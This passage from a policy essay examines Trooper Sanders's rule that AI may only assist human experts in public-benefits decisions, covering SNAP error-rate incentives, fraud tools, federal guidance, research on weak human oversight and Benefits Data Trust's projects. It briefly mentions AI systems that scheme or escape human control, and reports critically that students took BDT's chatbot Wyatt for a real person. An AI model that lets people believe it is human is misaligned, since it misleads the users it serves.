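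Wrongly refusing a household does not count toward the error rate, although USDA describes the rate as a measure of how accurately states determine who is eligible. The rate covers only households that receive benefits. USDA tracks wrongful denials and terminations in a separate measure, the case and procedural error rate, which doesn't affect what a state pays. The Brookings Institution, a research organization, also concluded that a wrongful rejection is not an error under the new law.

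A state therefore can't improve its rate by underpaying the families it accepts, but it can do so by turning away families whose cases are hard to get right, such as those with irregular wages. The supermarket cashier whose hours change every week is a risk to the state's budget only if the state approves her. Officials don't have to act on this incentive, and there is no published evidence that Michigan's tool has led to wrongful denials.

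The incentive seriously complicates Sanders's view that leadership matters most. A governor who never mentions cheats faces the same penalty as one who campaigns against them. Congress could fix much of the problem by counting wrongful denials toward the penalty.

### The case for stronger automated checks

Improper payments are a real problem. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, has estimated about $2.8 trillion in improper payments since fiscal 2003, its chief scientist told lawmakers (Thomas 2025, *Fraud and Improper Payments*). That total includes underpayments and payments that lacked enough paperwork to show whether they were correct. GAO separately estimates that fraud costs the federal government $233 billion to $521 billion a year. That estimate covers all federal spending, not just benefits, and uses data from 2018 to 2022, which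 include the worst of the pandemic.

The best evidence of large-scale benefits fraud comes from unemployment insurance. GAO estimated that criminals and others stole $100 billion to $135 billion during the pandemic, or 11 to 15 percent of the benefits paid. Even Gilman, a strong critic of fraud algorithms, accepts that organized groups used stolen identities and bots to file claims in several states at once. A computer can find in seconds that the same bank account appears on 300 applications, which a caseworker who sees one application at a time is unlikely to notice.

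Talcove (2026), in *Protecting the Safety Net*, told a Senate subcommittee that agencies should stop fraudulent claims before paying them, because stolen money is rarely recovered. He runs a LexisNexis company that sells services for this purpose, so it could profit if agencies took his advice. He also argued that agencies that can't tell criminals from genuine applicants add paperwork and delays for everyone, a point that should appeal to Sanders.

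This argument is strongest for identity checks. Checking whether an applicant is a real person who filed her own claim is very different from checking whether a real person's wages add up. MiDAS checked wages and treated mismatches as crimes. Success against identity thieves is therefore weak evidence for a tool that checks wages. Thomas himself warned that false positives can delay or deny payments to people entitled to them, and that if a model makes too many mistakes, staff will spend more time finding them than the model saves. He called a human in the loop "vital".

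Staff shortages are another argument for automation. Adcock (2026), in *Feeding America statement on the SNAP payment error rates release*, blamed payment errors partly on outdated technology and too few workers, and Knezek said Michigan could review only a small number of cases by hand. Leaving the work to people doesn't protect applicants if there aren't enough people to do it. ProPublica reported that more than 400,000 Arizonans, nearly 47 percent of the state's recipients, lost SNAP after July 2025 as an underfunded agency carried out the new federal rules. Some of them may have been ineligible under those rules, but it didn't take an algorithm to remove people on this scale, and applicants often face a backlog when agencies don't use software.

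### Federal guidance on human review

In April 2024 USDA and HHS each gave states guidance on using AI in benefits. USDA (2024) asked that AI never directly deny, reduce or end benefits. A trained person with the authority to overrule the system should check each recommendation to do so and be accountable for the result, and watching a batch of decisions go through would not be enough. USDA wanted staff who use a tool to calculate benefits to be able to do the calculation themselves. It also asked that appeals go to a human first, and that agencies stop using a tool if workers were accepting its output without proper scrutiny. HHS (2024) gave similar advice on human oversight and warned about people becoming a "rubber stamp", but called its recommendations "not mandatory".

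Both documents define AI to exclude software that only follows rules written by people. They encourage states to apply the same principles to such software, but their main provisions would not have covered the averaging in MiDAS.

The departments wrote their 2024 documents under an executive order on AI from President Biden, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025. HHS's *Compliance Plan for OMB M-25-21* (2025) describes the White House memo that HHS now follows, which concerns federal agencies' own use of AI. Neither department appears to have formally withdrawn its document, so states can still follow the advice, but they have little reason to fear consequences if they ignore it.

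USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025), a memo revised a month after Trump took office, requires states to get federal approval before they use AI in the program. A state must explain how the tool will affect access to SNAP and the work of its staff, how it will monitor accuracy, and how it will audit the tool's individual actions when someone appeals. States can use some other automation without prior approval if they notify USDA. In Texas, for example, a bot can start the process of ending benefits for a person who lives alone when official death records match the case exactly.

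Michigan's tool appears to need approval, since the memo covers both machine learning and software that flags cases for extra review. The ACLU of Michigan asked the department for its application to USDA or, if it never applied, for the records explaining why.

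## What Sanders asks governments to do, and the objections

In August 2023, eight months before the federal departments published their advice on human review, Sanders proposed a simpler rule. Under it, agencies could cautiously use AI for more of their low-risk, rote work, but where people's rights, safety or well-being are at stake, AI could only assist a human expert.

The line is hard to draw because a task that is rote for the worker can have serious consequences for the applicant. Reading a pay stub is data entry, but if the software reads $480 a week as $840, the supermarket cashier from the earlier example could lose her food aid. Axios reports that eligible people can lose benefits over discrepancies as small as slightly different incomes on two applications. A chatbot that gives wrong advice can do similar damage. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025), a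 law review article on AI in benefits agencies, reports that there are no public data on the accuracy of the chatbots or the human call centers that serve people claiming SNAP or unemployment benefits.

Sanders's rule makes the most sense if agencies sort tasks by what happens when the software gets them wrong. Software could then copy figures from pay stubs, but a caseworker would have to check the stub before the agency cut anyone's benefits based on those figures.

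### The military comparison

Sanders borrows the idea of a human in the loop from the military. Some weapons can now select and attack targets without human intervention, and he argues that governments can limit this by requiring people to stay in control of lethal force. He admits it is "an open question" whether human control can keep pace with the technology, and he calls the principle a first step.

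The comparison works well for accusations, because a fraud finding can do damage that is hard to undo and software should not act on one until a person has reviewed it. It works badly for applications, where delay also hurts applicants. Missouri's SNAP agency was so short of staff that many applicants could not get the interview they needed, and the agency denied them for missing it. A federal judge ordered the agency to report its call waiting times and how many people it was denying over interviews. Ho and colleagues use the case to show that an agency can violate people's rights without automating anything.

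A rule for benefits therefore also has to cover what happens while a case waits for human review. In *Rethinking the Loop*, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) suggest that when agencies can't review the software's decisions in time, they consider presuming people eligible. De Liban is the lawyer who sued Arkansas over its home care algorithm.

### Does the rule depend on AI being unable to think?

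Sanders justifies his rule by saying that "AI does not think" and calling thinking "an exclusively human power". This is a weak foundation, because a rule based on what AI can't do becomes harder to defend as models improve. By late 2026, AI models can work through a long rulebook, apply it to a case and explain the result. Philosophers can debate whether that counts as thinking, but a benefits agency can't wait for them to settle it.

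Human decisions are often flawed too. Ho and colleagues report that nearly half of SNAP denials in 2023 were improper or came without adequate notice. They think an AI tool that looks worrying in theory could be more accurate and fairer than overwhelmed caseworkers.

But there are better reasons for the rule. A caseworker can ask about facts missing from the file, such as the hours the cashier lost last week. An official can explain a decision at a hearing and lose her job over a reckless one. An applicant can argue with someone who can change the result. These reasons hold whether or not the software thinks, since Robodebt did only arithmetic and officials still treated its output as proof of a debt.

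Sanders's premise is more useful as advice to staff. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban recommend that agencies train workers not to attribute human abilities to AI, because this can lead them to overvalue its output. Even a joke that the computer "has a mind of its own" may lead a worker to assume that it is smarter than she is.

### What happens when people check the software

A more damaging objection is that people are bad at the checking Sanders asks them to do. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 40 such policies and concluded that people appear unable to provide the oversight expected of them. Green argues that the policies create "a false sense of security" and let agencies and vendors escape responsibility for the harm their algorithms do.

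Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban summarize experiments with similar findings. People struggle to judge how accurate an algorithm's advice is, even after training. They often follow bad advice even when they have evidence that it is wrong, and they sometimes overlook a problem because the system didn't alert them to it. One study found that people follow the advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. Appeals don't reliably catch these errors, because hearing officers often defer to the algorithm too or have no other criteria left to apply.

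The two still favor human oversight and write that it improves outcomes. They cite Green for this, although he says nearly the opposite in his abstract. They are more careful in their conclusion, where they write that people can make these systems more accountable only if they have the tools and resources to do it.

Time is the easiest of those resources to put numbers on. In the invented example from the first section, a scoring system flagged 5,850 households, of which 4,950 had done nothing wrong. Suppose three workers have a month to review the flags, with 130 hours each for the task:

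3 × 130 × 60 = 23,400 minutes

23,400 ÷ 5,850 = 4 minutes per household

Four minutes is too short to reach an employer by phone. If a proper check takes 45 minutes, the agency needs about 34 workers. If the three hurried workers clear half of the wrongful flags, 2,475 honest households will still be accused. The agency would technically comply with Sanders's rule because a person would have approved each accusation.

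A reviewer also needs the authority to reach a different answer. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want agencies to spell out whether staff can overrule the software entirely or only adjust its result within a certain margin. The nurses in Arkansas could not add any hours. The reviewer should see the original documents, the factors behind the software's result and how much weight each one had. Ideally, she should form her own view before seeing the software's recommendation, because a wrong recommendation then sways people less. Her managers shouldn't reward speed, and they should investigate if workers suddenly stop overruling the software. When the same error keeps coming up, someone senior has to fix the system so that caseworkers don't have to catch the error thousands of times.

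The authors warn that the cost of all this will probably offset some of the savings agencies hope for. They also admit that researchers haven't established which kind of oversight works best in benefits agencies or how to train people for it, so their list is sensible but largely untested there.

De Liban took a harder line in Connecticut Public's *TechTonic Justice's Kevin De Liban discusses how AI can cause problems* (2025), where he said that whenever government uses AI, "people get cut". That is too sweeping, and a lawyer who represents people harmed by these systems will mostly see the failures. But his claim is a good reason to ask whether an agency should use AI for a task at all before asking who will supervise it. Sanders addresses that question only briefly, when he suggests using clients' best interests to screen possible uses.

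### Measuring the decisions

Ho and colleagues propose that agencies measure how well the whole process works, including the people in it. They argue that constitutional due process, which protects people from losing benefits without fair procedures, already implies a duty to do this. An agency that doesn't know its error rate can't tell how likely it is to take away benefits wrongly. They concede that no existing law explicitly requires the kind of testing they want.

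Their model is the phone help line of the IRS, the federal tax agency. Government auditors first checked the line in 1978 and found that about 87 percent of its answers were correct. In 1989 the IRS tested software that told staff which questions to ask callers, and accuracy appeared to improve by 21 percent. The auditors then discovered that the IRS had not checked whether staff used the software properly, or at all. The White House budget office refused to fund the project further without more tests. The IRS has kept measuring accuracy, and by 2023 it reported that about 90 percent of its answers on tax law were correct.

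To apply Sanders's rule, an agency could take a sample of cases, have experts establish the right answers, and compare caseworkers who use the software with caseworkers who don't. It would count wrongful refusals and wrongful flags as well as overpayments. If the software doesn't help the caseworkers, the agency has little reason to buy it.

Critics could reply that testing only the AI penalizes agencies for modernizing, because nobody tests the human systems it replaces. Ho and colleagues take this objection seriously. They would match the amount of testing to the risk, allow small pilots with safeguards, and let agencies that have never measured how well their human staff perform start during the pilot.

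Measuring the accuracy of decisions would make Sanders's rule much stronger, because it could reveal reviewers who only rubber-stamp. It would also test his assumption that a person improves the decision. But a low average error rate doesn't help an applicant whose case was decided wrongly. An appeal may be the only way she can get her money, even though Ho and colleagues think individual appeals probably do little for accuracy across a whole system.

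### Transparency and appeals

Sanders doesn't set out an appeal procedure in his 2023 essay. He wants people to keep control of disputes, but he doesn't say what an agency should tell an applicant about the software's part in her case, how long she should have to object, or whether her benefits should continue in the meantime.

He may have been relying on existing law. Americans who lose benefits are generally entitled to notice, an explanation and a hearing before a human officer. According to Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, agencies often fail to provide these properly when an algorithm is involved. Their letters are vague, and some agencies refuse to release details of the system because they consider it protected intellectual property. Many applicants have no lawyer. Jo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied how far users trust benefits systems built on language models in *AI Trust Reshaping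 Administrative Burdens*. They too concluded that agencies need to disclose information based on evidence.

*AI's Potential in Public Services with Trooper Sanders*, a podcast interview from Regulating AI, lists transparency, explainability, reliability, public interest alignment, security, privacy and harm mitigation among the components of trustworthy AI. These are good qualities, but an applicant can't use a list of them to get a decision changed.

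Sanders has also voted for disclosure about federal police agencies' use of AI. In February 2024, the national advisory committee considered three recommendations from its law enforcement subcommittee. Two would narrow the exceptions that let agencies leave tools out of their public lists of AI uses, one for common commercial products and one for sensitive police work. The third would require agencies to write policies for using high-risk AI and, in most cases, publish them. Sanders voted to approve all three with edits, according to the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee's *Meeting Minutes* (2024).

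The votes show that he supports public disclosure, but they are weak evidence of his own views. The subcommittee wrote the text, no member voted against any of the three recommendations, and the minutes don't record which edits he wanted. The recommendations also leave out what a benefits applicant would need most, an explanation of her own case. When one member asked whether the policies should cover telling criminal defendants that AI had helped build the case against them, the subcommittee replied that the policies were meant to inform the public broadly, not to provide details of individual cases. Similarly, the cashier could learn from a public list that her state uses a scoring tool, but not why the tool picked her.

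### What workers and clients would do

Sanders applies the idea of a human in the loop to both frontline workers and the people who use benefits. Sanders says agencies should bring workers in early, base purchasing requirements on what workers know, and keep them involved throughout purchase and use. Clients should also have "a seat at the table", mainly through human-centered design. Leaders would choose AI projects, write purchasing requirements and evaluate the results based on clients' best interests.

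This is a very loose use of the term. A caseworker who reviews a decision can stop it, but a client at a planning meeting can only offer views that others may ignore. OECD's *Unlocking the potential of trustworthy AI in social security* lists oversight among its "guardrails" and treats engagement as a separate pillar.

In his November 2022 keynote, which Benefits Data Trust excerpted, Sanders said he wanted the people in the room to be half data scientists and half social workers and sociologists, with lawyers also testing the problem. He warned that models trained on written text underrepresent communities with strong oral traditions. He also told charities that good intentions could lead them to take ethical shortcuts, and that they should ask, "what harm could we also do?"

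Neither text gives workers or clients any power to refuse a system. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban go further, arguing that clients who can't approve or reject a system should at least be able to demand information from the agency and its contractors. They point out that 30 days may be too short to comment on a system that took years to build. They also want agencies to pay clients for their advice, without counting the money against their benefits. Otherwise an agency could pay the cashier for her advice and then reduce her food aid because of that income.

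Clients can recognize some errors faster than any caseworker. If software attaches another person's wage record to the cashier's file, she will know that the wages aren't hers. Officials can still ignore what she tells them, as Australian ministers ignored the welfare groups that explained the fault in Robodebt.

### What Benefits Data Trust did with AI

BDT's own projects were mostly on the safe side of Sanders's line. For example, BDT automated the rote work of cleaning the lists of people that states sent in many formats, so that it could start contacting them. Sanders said in the keynote that this freed four members of his team for other work. A mistake could still mean that someone never got a letter, but it could not take away a benefit she already had.

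In 2019, BDT and the College Board launched Wyatt, a chatbot that answered high school students' texted questions about the federal application for college aid. Maltz's *Connecting Students to Financial Aid* says that experts from the College Board, the US Department of Education and two other organizations helped shape its answers. By the end of February 2021, 55 percent of Wyatt's users had completed the application, compared with an estimated 42 percent of high school seniors nationally. But its more than 18,000 users all came from a scholarship program and had chosen to use the tool, so they may already have been more motivated. BDT said it still had to separate Wyatt's effect from differences in the kind of students who used it.

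In *Texting Chatbot Helps More High School Students to Apply for College Aid*, Sonalkar reports that in the following year's evaluation, users still had higher completion rates after BDT controlled for race, income, parental education and other factors. Those controls can't rule out a difference in motivation. The gap was widest in October and shrank later, so Wyatt may mainly have got students to apply earlier, which is still valuable where aid is first come, first served. In a survey, 96 percent of respondents were satisfied with Wyatt's answers, but only about 1,500 of 10,000 users took part, and some may have been satisfied with wrong answers.

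BDT also reported with some pride that several students thought Wyatt was a real person, which is a fault by any serious standard of transparency.

The Trustworthy AI and Human Services Learning Hub came closest to testing Sanders's rule. BDT planned it as a place where agencies, companies, researchers, unions, frontline workers and clients could try out AI, including uses that affect people's rights. Rockefeller Foundation's *Benefits Data Trust* lists a $250,000 grant for meetings and research on AI in benefits from December 2023 to November 2024. BDT closed three months before the grant was due to end. Benefits Data Trust's *Trustworthy AI and Human Services Learning Hub* offers a webinar and describes BDT as still planning the hub's activities and choosing what to test. The hub appears to have published no results.

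BDT had also partnered with Nava on a $3 million project, funded by the Gates Foundation and Google.org, to explore generative AI for people who help others apply for benefits (Nava, 2024). The project fits Sanders's idea of AI as an assistant, since the applicant would still deal with a person.

### Should agencies approve people automatically?

BDT's ambitions went well beyond chatbots. In *Our Vision for an Intelligent Human Services and Benefits Access System*, Rockwell, BDT's chief digital officer, imagined a system that would find people in need and automatically enroll those who qualified. In his example, an unemployment office learns that Regina, a single mother of two, has lost her job. It texts her to confirm, sets up her unemployment benefits and offers to enroll her in SNAP. The city also learns of the layoff, and a chatbot suggests food pantries and childcare.

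When Sanders announced the Learning Hub, he said BDT wanted everyone to be able to apply in under 20 minutes and get an answer within 24 hours. He also promised "human controlled automation". These goals are hard to combine because few agencies have enough caseworkers to examine every application properly within a day. Either caseworkers would have to check applications less thoroughly, or the software would have to decide some cases.

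Sanders's rule places the same strict limits on all eligibility decisions, whether they help or hurt the applicant. There is a good case for treating the two differently. If software approves the straightforward applications, caseworkers have more time for the difficult ones, and no one loses food aid because of a computer's mistake. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban's idea of presuming people eligible during delays rests on a similar judgment that wrongly withholding aid is worse than wrongly granting it.

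Automatic approval still needs limits. A family that wrongly receives money may later have to repay it. Software that approves the cashier for $200 when she should get $400 denies her half her benefit. Someone with irregular wages might also wait longer if the agency cut staff after automating the easy cases. Ho and colleagues note that the law requires civil servants hired under merit rules to certify SNAP households, and that it is unclear whether AI adjudication tools comply.

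Data collection could be the biggest problem. To help Regina before she asks, the system has to monitor people for signs of distress and share that information among agencies. Rockwell wrote that people could expect privacy and control of their data. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban warn that collecting so much information about poor families exposes them to child welfare investigations and immigration enforcement, sometimes because of inaccurate records.

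A reasonable compromise would let software approve people who have agreed to the use of their data, and require a person to make any decision to refuse, reduce or end a benefit. The agency should also bear the cost of overpayments made by its software. Otherwise, a quick approval could leave a family with a debt it could not have foreseen.

### States as regulators and customers

In April 2026 Sanders wrote about a much wider set of dangers, including self-improving AI, systems that scheme, the possible loss of human control, and more immediate harms, especially to children. He argued that states should lead in holding AI companies accountable because states already regulate health care, insurance, schools and much else.

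Sanders doesn't think new laws will be enough, since legislators move slowly and proof of harm may come too late. He says states should also use their spending and investments, existing regulations, technical standards and public pressure. Governors could issue executive orders and act together, and attorneys general and insurance commissioners could use their enforcement powers. He cites an order from California's governor that aims to help the state assess AI companies seeking its business, including how they deal with bias and civil rights violations.

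Purchasing power is useful only if officials check what they bought. Ho and colleagues describe the evaluation that California requires after large contracts for computer services. The form has yes-or-no boxes for whether the work was on time, within budget and in line with the contract. A vendor could pass with a tool that wrongly flags thousands of people if the contract set no limit on wrongful flags.

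Sanders doesn't address the conflict of interest states face because they run benefits systems themselves. He mentions Medicaid once, as a source of leverage over companies that want to sell AI in health care. But a state that buys a scoring tool for its own SNAP cases is the vendor's customer and hopes the tool will save money. If the tool wrongly flags people, a strict investigation would embarrass the state as well as the vendor. Sanders wants state attorneys general to police AI companies, but they would usually have to defend the state agency if those people sued.

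Green's alternative to relying on human reviewers could reduce this conflict. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show with evidence that the algorithm is appropriate and that any human oversight would work, and then win approval in a democratic review. State legislators might conduct that review, and they would at least have to vote in public. But they also write the budget, and they would have to find the money if the state's SNAP error rate stayed above 6 percent.
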